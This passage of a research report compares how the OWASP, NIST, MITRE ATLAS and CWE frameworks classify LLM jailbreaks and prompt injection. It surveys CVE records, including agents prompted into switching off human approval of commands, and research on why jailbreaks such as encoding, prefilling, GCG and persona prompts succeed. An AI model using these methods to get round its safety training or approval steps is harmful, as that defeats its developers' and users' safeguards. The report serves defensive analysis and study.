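The published weights don't fully explain why prompt injection stayed first. It ranked first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incidents, so a weighted average of its two ranks would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11, or 3.5. Invicti reports that the vote and the incidents fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If this means disclosure ranked second in both, its average would be 2, which would put it above prompt injection. OWASP may have averaged scores rather than ranks, or used its judgement to adjust the result.

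OWASP attributes the low incident count to a "defense effect". In a passage that Infosecurity Magazine quotes, it argues that teams work hard to stop injections, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the public record understates the danger because it leaves out the attacks that defenders prevented.

This is plausible, but a low count could have other causes. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in named products, and someone who fools a hosted chatbot may have no product version to report. People may also file an injection under its result, such as a data leak. Successful injections may also be rarer than practitioners think. The counts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, though Invicti concludes from them that the defences are working.

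The defence effect is also less convincing as a complete explanation because sensitive information disclosure ranks high in both the vote and the incidents, even though companies presumably work hard to prevent data leaks too. A better test would compare organisations with strong and weak defences against injection. If OWASP is right, those with weak defences should suffer many more successful attacks. Records of blocked attempts would also help by showing how often attackers try.

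The ranking is even less informative about jailbreaks because it doesn't list them separately. A team can't tell from it whether jailbreaks are more or less urgent than instructions hidden in documents.

### Limiting the damage when a model fails

OWASP's main advice, as Invicti quotes it, is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead build the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. In a press release, OWASP (2026) quotes the list's founder, Steve Wilson, who recommends enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do.

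This is good advice for most of the list's readers. A company that builds a customer service agent on another firm's model usually can't change the model's safety training, but it can decide which records the agent may open and how large a refund it may approve. These limits hold whether the attacker uses a persona, an encoding or a new method. They resemble restricted database permissions, which reduce the damage from SQL injection without removing the flaw.

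OWASP's central recommendation helps least when the harm is the reply itself. If a chatbot with no tools explains how to make a dangerous substance, removing permissions can't prevent the harm. The service could add an output classifier, but an attacker may be able to fool that too. The main task is then to repair the model or its filters.

OWASP has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. According to Invicti, the older list covers a model used as a component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts through tools, keeps memories between sessions and triggers further events. The refund agent would need both lists. The agentic list is relevant to jailbreaks mainly because it covers what an attacker can do with a model after fooling it.

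### NIST's terminology

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025) is a taxonomy and glossary of attacks on machine learning and defences against them. It gives researchers, standards writers and people who manage AI systems a shared vocabulary. NIST sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge.

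For generative models, NIST separates direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the user, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in outside material that the model reads. Jailbreaks are direct prompting attacks that aim to get around restrictions on the model's output. Direct prompting is a very broad class for someone repairing a model, because a user can send any of the jailbreak families described earlier in a direct prompt.

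### How the frameworks relate jailbreaks to prompt injection

The three frameworks draw the boundary between jailbreaks and prompt injection in different places. ATLAS has separate techniques for them, but the descriptions overlap. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP defines prompt injection as input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. Most jailbreaks fit that definition. A Japanese digest by TechFeed also lists direct and indirect jailbreaks under OWASP's prompt injection entry, though the digest is only a second-hand source for how OWASP uses the word "jailbreak". NIST divides the attacks mainly by who supplies the text.

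The table applies these definitions to three cases.

| Case | ATLAS | OWASP | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user encodes a request for weapon instructions | Jailbreak and obfuscation, and arguably direct prompt injection | Prompt injection | Direct prompting attack |
| Hidden text on a web page makes an assistant forward private emails | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection, leading to sensitive information disclosure | Indirect prompt injection |
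| Someone retrains a downloaded model so that it stops refusing | Jailbreak | Possibly data and model poisoning | Neither type of prompting attack |

These differences can change incident counts and the choice of defence. Suppose a company records 100 attacks, of which 80 are encoded requests from users and 20 are instructions hidden in web pages. Under OWASP's definition, all 100 are prompt injections, while an analyst who separates jailbreaks from injections would report only 20 injections. To prevent tool misuse, MITRE recommends stopping an assistant from using tools automatically after it reads untrusted pages. This may prevent much of the damage from the 20 hidden instructions, but it would do nothing about the 80 encoded requests if those users only wanted harmful text.

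Invicti reports that the 2026 edition of the OWASP Top 10 has an appendix mapping its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, CWE and two NIST documents, but not NIST AI 100-2. The appendix lists the version of each framework it uses, which matters because Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly. The mapping can help a security team find related advice, though it can't recover details that the original label left out.

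A developer who has to repair a model will often find the most useful guidance in these frameworks' narrower entries. In the first section's example, a red team got an encoded request past a chat model. For such a case, ATLAS's jailbreak entry suggests better guardrails, guidelines and training, while its obfuscation entry suggests decoding the input before inspecting it. OWASP advises limiting what the model can do if an attack succeeds. The developer still has to find out whether the filter failed to decode the text, the chat model failed to refuse it, or both. One way is to test the filter and the model separately, giving each the plain and encoded versions, and see where the results differ.

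## Does CWE have a place for jailbreaks?

CWE classifies causes, so it may help with that kind of diagnosis. The closest established entry is CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, and MITRE published it that November. A copy of the entry kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident centre, also credits two proposals from 2023.

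### What CWE-1427 covers

MITRE defines the weakness as building a prompt from outside data in a way that makes the model confuse the user's input with the developer's instructions. This puts the fault in the code that assembles the prompt. But MITRE adds in the longer description that language models treat all instructions as legitimate, which puts at least part of the fault in the model. Where the fault lies matters to a company that builds on another firm's model, because it can usually change only its own code.

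CWE-1427 is a base-level weakness, like CWE-89. Its parent is the class CWE-77, command injection, in which a program builds a command from outside text without neutralising the "special elements" that could change the command. That class suits SQL and operating system commands, where a limited set of characters has a special meaning. It suits prompts less well because an attacker can change a prompt's instructions with an ordinary English sentence.

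The same problem affects the mitigations. MITRE rates sanitising the input by removing "misleading or dangerous characters" as highly effective, and separating the user's text from the developer's as moderately effective. It gives no rating for training, fine-tuning or outside guardrails. The high rating is reasonable for a field that should contain only a number, but hard to justify for a chatbot, since MITRE itself warns that attackers can insert instructions in "plain human language".

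An engineer who receives this label also has several places to look, because MITRE says developers can introduce the weakness through the application's design, code, configuration, or model integration, or through training that didn't account for malicious input. MITRE recommends detecting it by trying known attacks and reviewing the design. It doesn't list static analysis, which is a main way of finding SQL injection. A static analysis tool could trace outside text to the point where it enters a prompt, but many applications put outside text in prompts on purpose, and the tool couldn't predict whether the model would follow instructions in that text.

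### A fixed format and a secret token

MITRE repairs its two examples very differently. It fixes the first, the application that wrote a pirate poem, by making it accept only well-formed CWE numbers. An attacker can still enter a number that doesn't exist, but can't enter an instruction. The repair doesn't depend on how the model behaves, and a programmer can check it by reading a few lines of code.

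In the second example, a joke-telling agent has a secret token in its system prompt. A user asks the agent to repeat what it knows about the secret, and it tells a joke and then reveals the token. MITRE first suggests adding instructions to the system prompt to refuse such requests. It says this significantly reduces the risk, but warns that nobody can confirm they have eliminated the behaviour without thorough testing and continuous monitoring. An attacker might avoid the words in the new instructions, or ask for the token in a different form.

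The corrected code in version 4.19.1 of CWE is also a poor demonstration. It includes the new instructions but leaves out the line that contained the token, perhaps for brevity. An agent running that code couldn't reveal the token whatever its instructions were.

MITRE then suggests a better repair, redesigning the agent so that its instructions contain no secrets. Like the check on CWE numbers, this works for every possible prompt. Neither repair is available for a typical jailbreak. A general chatbot can't limit its users to a fixed format, and its developer can't remove dangerous knowledge from the model as easily as a programmer deletes a token from a file.

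### Why most jailbreaks don't fit

MITRE tells analysts to use CWE-1427 only if the flaw involves improper neutralisation while the product generates a prompt. If the main concern is jailbreaking, MITRE says "the root cause might be a different weakness" but doesn't name one.

An example shows the reason for the exclusion. Suppose a chat service marks the user's message clearly enough that the model never mistakes it for the developer's instructions. A user sends a Base64-encoded request for weapon-building instructions, and the model decodes and answers it. The model should have refused this request from any user. It answered even though the request was correctly marked as the user's, so a better way of assembling the prompt wouldn't have helped.

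Some jailbreaks fit in CWE. If a developer uses the system prompt to forbid a topic, and a user gets around the rule by telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, the model has treated the user's text as if it had the developer's authority. Text formatted to look like a message from the developer fits even better, because MITRE recommends keeping markup tags and similar model-specific syntax out of user input, and a programmer can find the code that should remove them. But removing them only stops forgeries that rely on the real markers, so a user can still claim in plain words to be the developer.

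CWE-1427 therefore does not correspond to any single jailbreak family. It covers some instruction overrides, probably excludes most role-play and encoding attacks, and does not specifically address many-shot prompting.

### What companies fixed

The CVE records that cite CWE-1427 show how people use it. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 19 such records in mid-October 2026. The table describes ten of them, which concern eight products.

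| Product | What went wrong | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Eclipse Theia, a programming tool (two records) | An AI agent read file and folder names without separating them from its instructions. Files in a project could also replace its system prompt. | 1.71.0 |
| Windsurf, a programming tool | The program added a file's name to the user's prompt, and the model followed instructions in the name. | None listed |
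| nnU-Net, image analysis software | An automatic workflow put text from public issue reports into an agent's prompt. | 2.4.1 |
| GitLab, a service for storing and managing code | A user could insert text into an agent's instructions and perhaps run commands in another user's name. | 19.2.8, 19.3.5 and 19.4.2 |
| Amazon Strands Agents Tools (two records) | A prompt could switch off the step in which a person approves commands. | 0.8.0 for one tool, 0.8.5 for another |
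| MoviePilot, a media program | Text on a web page could lead the model to run commands and mark them as confirmed. | None listed |
| MCP Calculate Server, a calculator for AI agents | The server ran mathematical expressions as program code without checking them. | 0.1.1 |
| Millie, a customer chatbot | A user could obtain answers that the chatbot's restrictions prohibited. | 3.6.0, which the record also lists as affected |

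Of the 19 records, 15 give a fixed version, which is always a new version of the product. None describes a retrained model as the fix. The records rarely explain what the programmers changed, so an update could have included a different model or a new system prompt. But most of the faults described are in the surrounding software, such as code that loads a file automatically or gives an agent too much access.

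The label helps with some of these faults. Windsurf and Theia both passed file names to a model, and their records appeared eight months apart. An engineer who read the first could have searched other programming tools for places where file names enter a prompt. A later record listed by CIRCL is more precise, and includes the function, source file and patch for a flaw in DeepSeek-Reasonix, another AI product.

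In other cases a different label would be more useful. The calculator runs any expression it receives, and an attacker could exploit that flaw without fooling a model. Its record also lists CWE-94, code injection, which describes the problem adequately on its own.

When the label misses the specific mistake, a similar one can turn up in another tool, as the two Amazon records show. Amazon published the first on 3 August 2026, after fixing a tool that runs operating system commands. The tool was supposed to ask a person for approval, but a prompt could make the model turn that step off. Twenty-two days later, Amazon published the second record, for its Python tool, where a prompt could turn off approval by passing the setting through a third tool. MoviePilot has a similar fault, because the model itself confirms that a dangerous command is acceptable.

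All three records cite CWE-1427, which focuses on the prompt, but their shared mistake is letting the model control a safeguard meant to restrain it. A programmer could fix this by taking the safeguard's setting from the application's configuration and ignoring any value the model supplies, then search every other tool for the same kind of setting. An older entry, CWE-807, covers programs that rely on untrusted input for a security decision and points to this repair more directly.

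In its mapping note, MITRE also says that a different weakness may be the cause when a product builds prompts from third-party material it shouldn't have trusted, as can happen in indirect prompt injection. Several companies used CWE-1427 for such cases anyway. The Eclipse Foundation, which maintains Theia, added CWE-829, which covers including functionality from an untrusted source. That label suggests a concrete change, which is to stop loading prompt files from projects the user hasn't marked as trusted.

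### The Millie chatbot

The Millie record is the closest of the 19 to a jailbreak. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, published it in March 2026. According to the copy at GCVE, an attacker could phrase a question so that a "yes" answer led the model to carry out an attached instruction. The chatbot then returned prohibited information or did unrelated work at its owner's expense. INCIBE says this evaded restrictions that developers had set during the model's training.

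INCIBE chose CWE-1427, although MITRE notes that jailbreaks belong elsewhere. The choice is understandable, since MITRE doesn't specify where. The description also mixes two failures. A customer service bot breaks its owner's rules about topics if it helps with homework, and a safety rule if it gives dangerous instructions. Separating the developer's instructions from the user's might help prevent the first failure, but the second could still occur.

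It is also unclear what the company, 1millionbot, repaired. Version 3.6.0 is listed in the record as both the affected version and the one that fixed the problem. The record also refers to an OpenAI access key, so the chatbot probably uses a model hosted by OpenAI. In that case, 1millionbot could have changed its prompt, its filters or its choice of model, but probably not the model's original safety training. A developer of another chatbot who read this record would learn that the attack exists, but little about how to prevent it.

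The list is too short to show how common such flaws are. CIRCL counted 29 records by mid-November, ten more than GCVE had listed a month earlier. This fast rise may partly reflect analysts becoming more familiar with the label. Jailbreaks of hosted models may be missing from the list because the models' developers fix them without publishing a CVE record.

### CWE's other AI entries

In April 2026, MITRE gathered the 17 weaknesses most relevant to AI into one list, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. Thirteen are general software weaknesses, such as code injection and missing authorisation. The four specific to AI are CWE-1427 and three others that might each describe part of a jailbreak.

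The oldest of the three, CWE-1039, covers automated recognition systems that fail to handle input altered to make them recognise the wrong thing. MITRE's examples are images and audio, but an encoded request that a safeguard classifier labels harmless also seems to fit the definition. CWE would then cover the part of an encoding jailbreak that gets past the classifier. The entry is at class level, though, so it gives little detail about which alterations a classifier should handle or how. It also doesn't cover a chat model that correctly interprets a harmful request and answers it.

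CWE-1426 covers products that use a generative model without adequately checking its output against a security, content or privacy policy. A chatbot that displays dangerous instructions without any check has this weakness, and adding the missing check is a clear repair. MITRE's *CWE-1426* recommends running the model without special privileges, because its output can't be trusted. It also suggests "semantic comparators", which compare texts by meaning.

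The label is less informative if a check already exists. MITRE applies it to products that validate output "insufficiently", and any successful jailbreak suggests that the validation was insufficient. The developer would still have to work out why the check failed. CWE-20 has the same problem when analysts apply it to any program that accepted bad input.

The CWE Program added the newest of the three, CWE-1434, in September 2025. The entry covers settings that make a model produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs. One is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. A model that usually refuses a request might answer it more often at a higher temperature. The developer can find and change this setting, and MITRE's *CWE-1434* allows analysts to assign the entry to real flaws. But a safer setting only lowers the chance of a bad reply, and it doesn't explain why role-play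 or encoding made that reply possible.

An encoding jailbreak could therefore have up to three CWE labels, depending on the product: CWE-1039 for the input filter, CWE-1426 for a missing output check, and CWE-1434 for the model's settings. These labels would give the developer specific components to inspect, which the family name alone doesn't do. None covers the central failure, that the model's safety training didn't extend to encoded requests.

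In a research note attached to the CWE list, MITRE reported that, as of April 2026, it had difficulty separating common attacks on AI from "the underlying weaknesses", partly because much of the research concentrated on attacks. It also argued that the distinction between instructions and data may matter less for CWE than AI researchers assume. CWE defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether that behaviour comes from code, a design, a setting or training data. On this view, a jailbreak weakness would need a description of the behaviour narrow enough to suggest a repair, but not a faulty line of code.

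### CWE 5.0

MITRE released CWE 5.0 on 28 October 2026. The release added 16 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). MITRE also revised the examples in CWE-1427, but the entry still says that jailbreaks might have a different root cause, without identifying that cause. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that none of the 16 is a dedicated jailbreak entry.

Some of the structural changes would make a jailbreak entry easier to write. Editors can now link a mistake, a detection method or a mitigation to a stage of AI development. In CIRCL's copy of CWE-1427, for example, one way of introducing the weakness is labeled "AI: Training". The jailbreak entry could use the same label to separate gaps in safety training from faults in a filter. Editors can also record that two weaknesses overlap and explain how they differ, which would help with prompts that combine several methods.

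As of the September 2026 copy of *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, MITRE's defensive catalogue, D3FEND, doesn't yet link CWE-1427 to any defensive techniques or attacks. GCVE also shows no CAPEC attack patterns for it. The CWE entry lists several defences, but an engineer can't follow links from the weakness to a catalogued defence, or from an attack to the weakness. Some companies have supplied their own links. Amazon, for instance, connected both of its records to CAPEC's entry for command injection.

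### Is prompt injection like SQL injection?

CWE lists command injection as the parent of CWE-1427, which implies that prompts resemble commands. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) disputed the comparison in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, arguing that developers who expect a similar fix may underestimate the danger.

A parameterised query lets a database keep commands separate from values, but a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Labels such as "system" and "user" influence the prediction, but no part of the model enforces them. The NCSC therefore concluded that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection and should limit what a model can do when an injection succeeds.

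The NCSC also compared the model to a "confused deputy", an older security term for a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check whose authority it is using. The NCSC considered a language model inherently confusable because it can't make that check reliably.

One reply is to put the boundary outside the model, as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) does with a system called CaMeL. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a colleague's address in some meeting notes and send her a report. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to read the notes, extract the address, and send the report. A second model, which can't use tools, extracts the address from the notes. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

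If the notes contain an attacker's hidden instruction to delete the user's files, that instruction never reaches the model that writes the program, so it can't add a deletion step. This is much like a parameterised query, with the first model's program in place of the SQL command. The attacker might still trick the second model into extracting the wrong address. The software can catch this with a rule about who may receive the report, because it tracks that the address came from an untrusted document.

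The design restores part of the analogy but has drawbacks. It works best when the first model can plan the task before reading the documents, and someone has to write the rules about where data may go. It also doesn't protect text-only replies. An attacker could still make an assistant write a misleading summary of a document, since that requires no forbidden action.

The NCSC's argument and CaMeL are both about keeping an outsider's text from gaining the user's or developer's authority. In a jailbreak, however, the attacker is usually the user. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, even when the request is for dangerous information. Developers could therefore solve prompt injection completely and still face most jailbreaks.

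### CVE rules and severity scores

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Its rules don't exclude flaws merely because they involve AI. A jailbreak that makes an agent leak customer records clearly qualifies. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to make a poison is harder to classify, because it may harm a stranger while leaving the system's data and operation intact.

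The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has the same limits. It scores a flaw from 0 to 10, based mainly on how easy it is to exploit and how badly it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. INCIBE scored the Millie flaw 8.7, with a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. But if the prohibited information came from the model's general knowledge, no secret was exposed in the usual sense.

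MoviePilot also scores 8.7 under the same version of CVSS, even though its flaw lets an attacker run commands on the computer that hosts it. A flaw in the monitoring product OpsTree REMS, whose assistant could reveal its hidden instructions to a logged-in user, scores 5.3. INCIBE scored Millie, while the security company VulnCheck scored the other two, so differences in judgement may partly explain why Millie's score is as high as MoviePilot's. The scores don't measure how dangerous a chatbot's answer is, how much it adds to what an attacker could find elsewhere, or how many other prohibited questions the chatbot would answer if an attacker used the same method.

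### Bug bounties

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, have often treated jailbreaks separately. When OpenAI opened its programme in April 2023, it excluded them because it didn't consider model safety problems individual bugs that it could fix directly. Google also left jailbreaks out of the AI bounty it announced in October 2025 and asked people to report them through its products' feedback tools.

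Anthropic has paid for some jailbreaks, under narrower terms. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for "universal" jailbreaks of a classifier system designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is a single method that obtains answers to many prohibited questions. Limiting the bounty to these jailbreaks avoids paying for each reworded prompt and rewards the attacks that matter most. A report of a universal jailbreak shows that a weakness is broad, but the developer still has to find its cause.

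## Do the families share deeper causes?

Several research groups have looked for shared causes by sorting jailbreaks according to why they work. If several families share a cause, a developer could weaken them all by repairing it once, just as a parameterised query blocks many differently worded SQL injections.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two causes. The first is "competing objectives". Developers train a chat model to predict likely text, follow instructions and be safe, and these goals can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt for which a refusal would go against the first two. The second is "mismatched generalisation", which occurs where general training covers more than safety training does. Many encoding attacks exploit this gap.

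Wei and colleagues used competing objectives to explain why jailbreaks that tell the model how to begin its reply work. Training penalises the model for refusing harmless instructions, so it begins with the requested phrase, and a refusal is then unlikely to follow. They gave the same explanation for DAN role-play prompts and for prompts that forbid the usual words of refusal. They attributed attacks that use codes, translation, split-up words or long lists of unrelated requests to mismatched generalisation.

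Some families fit both causes. Among constrained output formats, Wei and colleagues put a ban on long words under competing objectives, because the model's formally worded refusals would probably break it. They put requests for JSON under mismatched generalisation. Base64 also seems to draw on both. On GPT-4, encoding only the request worked for 9 per cent of 32 harmful prompts, and asking only for an encoded reply worked for 6 per cent, but doing both worked for 34 per cent. The encoded start of a reply may discourage refusal as a prescribed opening does.

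The researchers tested their explanations by changing one part of an attack at a time. An eager opening worked on GPT-4 for 22 per cent of the prompts, while a plain greeting worked for 6 per cent. Forbidding refusal words worked for 25 per cent, and reversing those rules worked for none. These results fit the explanations, but the samples are small. The eager opening succeeded about seven times and the plain greeting about twice.

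Both causes also helped Wei and colleagues design new attacks. Their best combination used methods based on each cause and worked on GPT-4 for 94 per cent of the 32 prompts, then for 93 per cent of another 317 that they had not seen while designing it. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not interpret the Base64 prompts that worked on GPT-4, which fits the prediction from mismatched generalisation that new abilities make new attacks possible. Still, an attack can succeed for a reason its designer did not intend. The researchers had no access to the models' weights or training data, and they called their confirmation indirect.

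Researchers were still using the same two causes to explain jailbreaks in April 2026, when *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* set out to test mismatched generalisation with compound attacks. The paper hypothesises that a model may resist several techniques separately but fail when an attacker combines them, because the combination is less like anything in its safety training. A successful compound attack isn't enough to confirm this, because each added technique may also increase the pressure on the model to comply. A tester could separate the two explanations by adding harmless but unfamiliar material to a prompt without adding pressure to answer.

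### Training domains and life-cycle stages

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2026) maps the two causes onto regions of training data and adds a third. The largest region is all the text from general training. Inside it are two smaller, overlapping regions, which contain the helpful and the harmful replies used in safety training. Competing objectives arise in the overlap, where a reply is both helpful and harmful. Mismatched generalisation arises in the area that safety training did not cover. The third cause, "lack of robustness", arises in parts of the harmful region with too few examples, where a small change to a prompt can turn a refusal into an answer.

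In the 2025 preprint of this work, Peláez-González and colleagues placed rare languages and ciphers under mismatched generalisation, and personas, persuasion and many-shot prompts under competing objectives. They placed most automatically optimised prompts under lack of robustness. A fourth category, "mixed attacks", covers attacks that exploit at least two of these three causes.

Whether an attack counts as mismatched generalisation or lack of robustness depends on whether the safety training had no relevant examples or too few. Outsiders usually can't check this because companies rarely publish the training data. The robustness category also seems to be defined as much by the attacker's method as by the model's fault. It includes programs that rewrite a request in readable language, but such a program may well produce a persona or an appeal to authority, which the scheme elsewhere treats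 as competing objectives.

A narrower division in the scheme is more useful for repairs. Peláez-González and colleagues separate mismatched generalisation in the input, such as a request in a rare language, from mismatched generalisation in the output, where an attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply or changes the settings that control how it picks words. A company that hosts a model can prevent the output attacks by not offering users those controls. An engineer can remove the relevant function and check that it is gone. This doesn't work for a model with public weights, because its users run their own software.

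The scheme also shows gaps in the known attacks, which a red team could use to plan its tests. For example, Peláez-González and colleagues knew of no attack that divided competing objectives between an image and a text, but they expected that one might work.

Another scheme begins with the stage at which a weakness enters the model. In 2026, Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, classified 43 jailbreak methods from 36 papers. Their four weaknesses are:

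- unfamiliar input, which safety training covered poorly
- human patterns of behaviour, such as deference to authority, that the model learned from its training text
- diluted attention, where long or distracting text draws the model's processing away from the harmful part
- dependence on the opening, where the model continues a reply without going back to judge what it has written

The first two causes come from training, and the other two from how a model processes and generates text. Zhou and colleagues propose defences for each. To address unfamiliar input, they suggest safety training in more languages and subjects. To address learned behaviour, they suggest training models to resist role-play and appeals to authority. They also suggest dividing the input into segments to counter diluted attention, and checking the text during and after generation to counter dependence on the opening.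 These proposals are more concrete than telling a developer to improve alignment, but Zhou and colleagues did not test them.

Most attacks fall into more than one class. By a count of the survey's table, 31 of the 43 methods are labeled with at least two of the four weaknesses, and two methods are labeled with all four. Many-shot prompting is labeled with three. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to work out how much each weakness contributes to an attack's success. Their definitions include quantities that researchers can't yet measure directly, such as the model's capacity to reflect on its own reply.

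Some labels are also surprising. The survey classifies GCG partly under learned human behaviour because GCG searches for prompts that work. Three people labelled every method independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but agreement among the scheme's designers doesn't show that a developer could find the named weakness in a particular model.

### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed a measurable cause in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a reply, which they called "shallow" alignment. The model learns to open with a refusal, but little restrains it if the reply begins another way.

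Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1 per cent of the time. The version of the model without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6 per cent of the instructions, but starting its replies with the opening of a refusal cut that rate to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the phrase. Safety training could therefore help a model do well in ordinary tests by teaching it little more than how to begin a refusal.

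To see whether this had happened, the researchers compared the two versions of the model token by token on the same harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ:

D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to a possible next token v, q(v) is the probability that the version without safety training gives to the same token, and the sum covers all possible tokens. D is zero when the two versions make identical predictions. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones in both Llama and Google's open Gemma models.

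A short formula shows why this matters. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest | first token)

Training can make the whole answer very unlikely by reducing only the first factor. If an attacker supplies the first token, a technique called prefilling, only the second factor matters, and it may still be close to one. When Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully in 42.1 per cent of cases. With 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0 per cent.

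The usual training methods rarely teach a model to stop after it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example replies have no natural reason to begin a harmful answer and then refuse. A model that learns from scores on its own replies soon opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, so it rarely produces a harmful beginning from which it could learn to recover.

Shallow alignment would be a shared cause of prefilling, prescribed openings and GCG, whose search usually aims for an agreeable first phrase. It would also explain why changing settings such as temperature, a weakness covered by CWE-1434, can produce a jailbreak, since an unusual first token may be enough. Qi and colleagues extended the explanation to retraining, which ATLAS files under the same identifier as jailbreak prompts. Six small updates on 100 harmful examples raised Llama's rate of harmful replies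 from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent, and changed its predictions most for the first few tokens of a reply.

The shallow alignment hypothesis explains less about role-play, encoding and persuasion attacks, where the model usually generates the compliant opening itself. It can explain why the model then keeps complying, but not why it failed to refuse at the start.

Qi and colleagues also tried a repair. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. In about half of the training cases, the reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then turned into a refusal. They added ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent. They used two sets of requests for the last two attacks.

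| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling with 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling with 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG | 36.5 and 65.6 | 18.4 and 19.0 |
| Changed word-choice settings | 54.9 and 84.3 | 11.3 and 1.0 |

This is better evidence of a shared cause than a classification is, because the researchers changed the proposed cause and several attacks became weaker together. On a test of general usefulness, the model's score against a reference model fell only slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. But GCG still worked almost one time in five, so its search probably exploits something besides the shallow opening. The comparison also covers only one small model from 2023 and includes no role-play, persuasion or encoding attacks.

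Fine-tuning attacks needed a different repair. When Qi and colleagues limited how far fine-tuning could change the first five tokens, the success rate of an attack with harmful examples fell from 88.9 per cent to 4.6 per cent. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could impose this limit, but someone with a private copy of the weights could leave it out.

Later work supports the idea that depth matters. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with direct preference optimisation, which commonly trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Across three models, the staged method suppressed unsafe replies about three times as strongly in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where shallow training has usually lost its effect, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The paper links this to better resistance to prefilling. The staged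 method may have changed more than depth, so this evidence is less direct than an experiment that alters depth alone.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) complicates the explanation by reporting that an internal signal of harmfulness becomes clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. The signal is strong when researchers insert, partway through the reply, the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, but much weaker at the last token the model has written. A model can therefore contain information that its reply is harmful and still continue writing it. On this account, the shallow part is the link between that information and the decision to refuse, and a developer might repair it by checking the signal at intervals and stopping the reply if it indicates harm.

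### Evidence from inside models

Jailbreak families that share a cause might also have similar effects on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Two 2024 studies looked for such similarities and reached different conclusions.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests on four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. For each type that worked well, they recorded the activations at the end of a request with the jailbreak, subtracted those for the same request without it, and averaged the differences. The average is a "jailbreak vector", a list of numbers that represents how that type of jailbreak changes the activations.

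The vectors for different types pointed in broadly similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers then took jailbreaks that had succeeded and subtracted a vector from the model's activations while it wrote its reply. Whether the vector came from the same type of jailbreak or another type, the average success rate fell from 100 per cent to below 14 per cent, and often to zero. Even the vector from GCG's nonsense strings stopped readable jailbreaks. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left the success rate between 57 and 71 per cent.

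Adding the vectors had the opposite effect, making the models answer 27 to 93 per cent of plain harmful requests, compared with 0 to 19 per cent for a random vector. This suggests the vectors contain something that helps jailbreaks succeed. But the shared part could be quite general. Every jailbreak prompt differs from a plain request, so subtracting any of the vectors may just make the prompt more like the plain request the model already refuses.

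Ball and colleagues tested a more specific explanation, that jailbreaks make a request seem less harmful to the model. They found a direction in the activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and most successful jailbreaks moved the activations away from its harmful end. But the size of the change didn't predict success. One persona prompt worked on 97 per cent of requests to the Qwen model but reduced the harmfulness signal relatively little. The effect was also weaker in another model, MPT. They concluded that other mechanisms may exist. They left out Base64, multi-turn and many-shot attacks, so they didn't test whether these share the mechanism.

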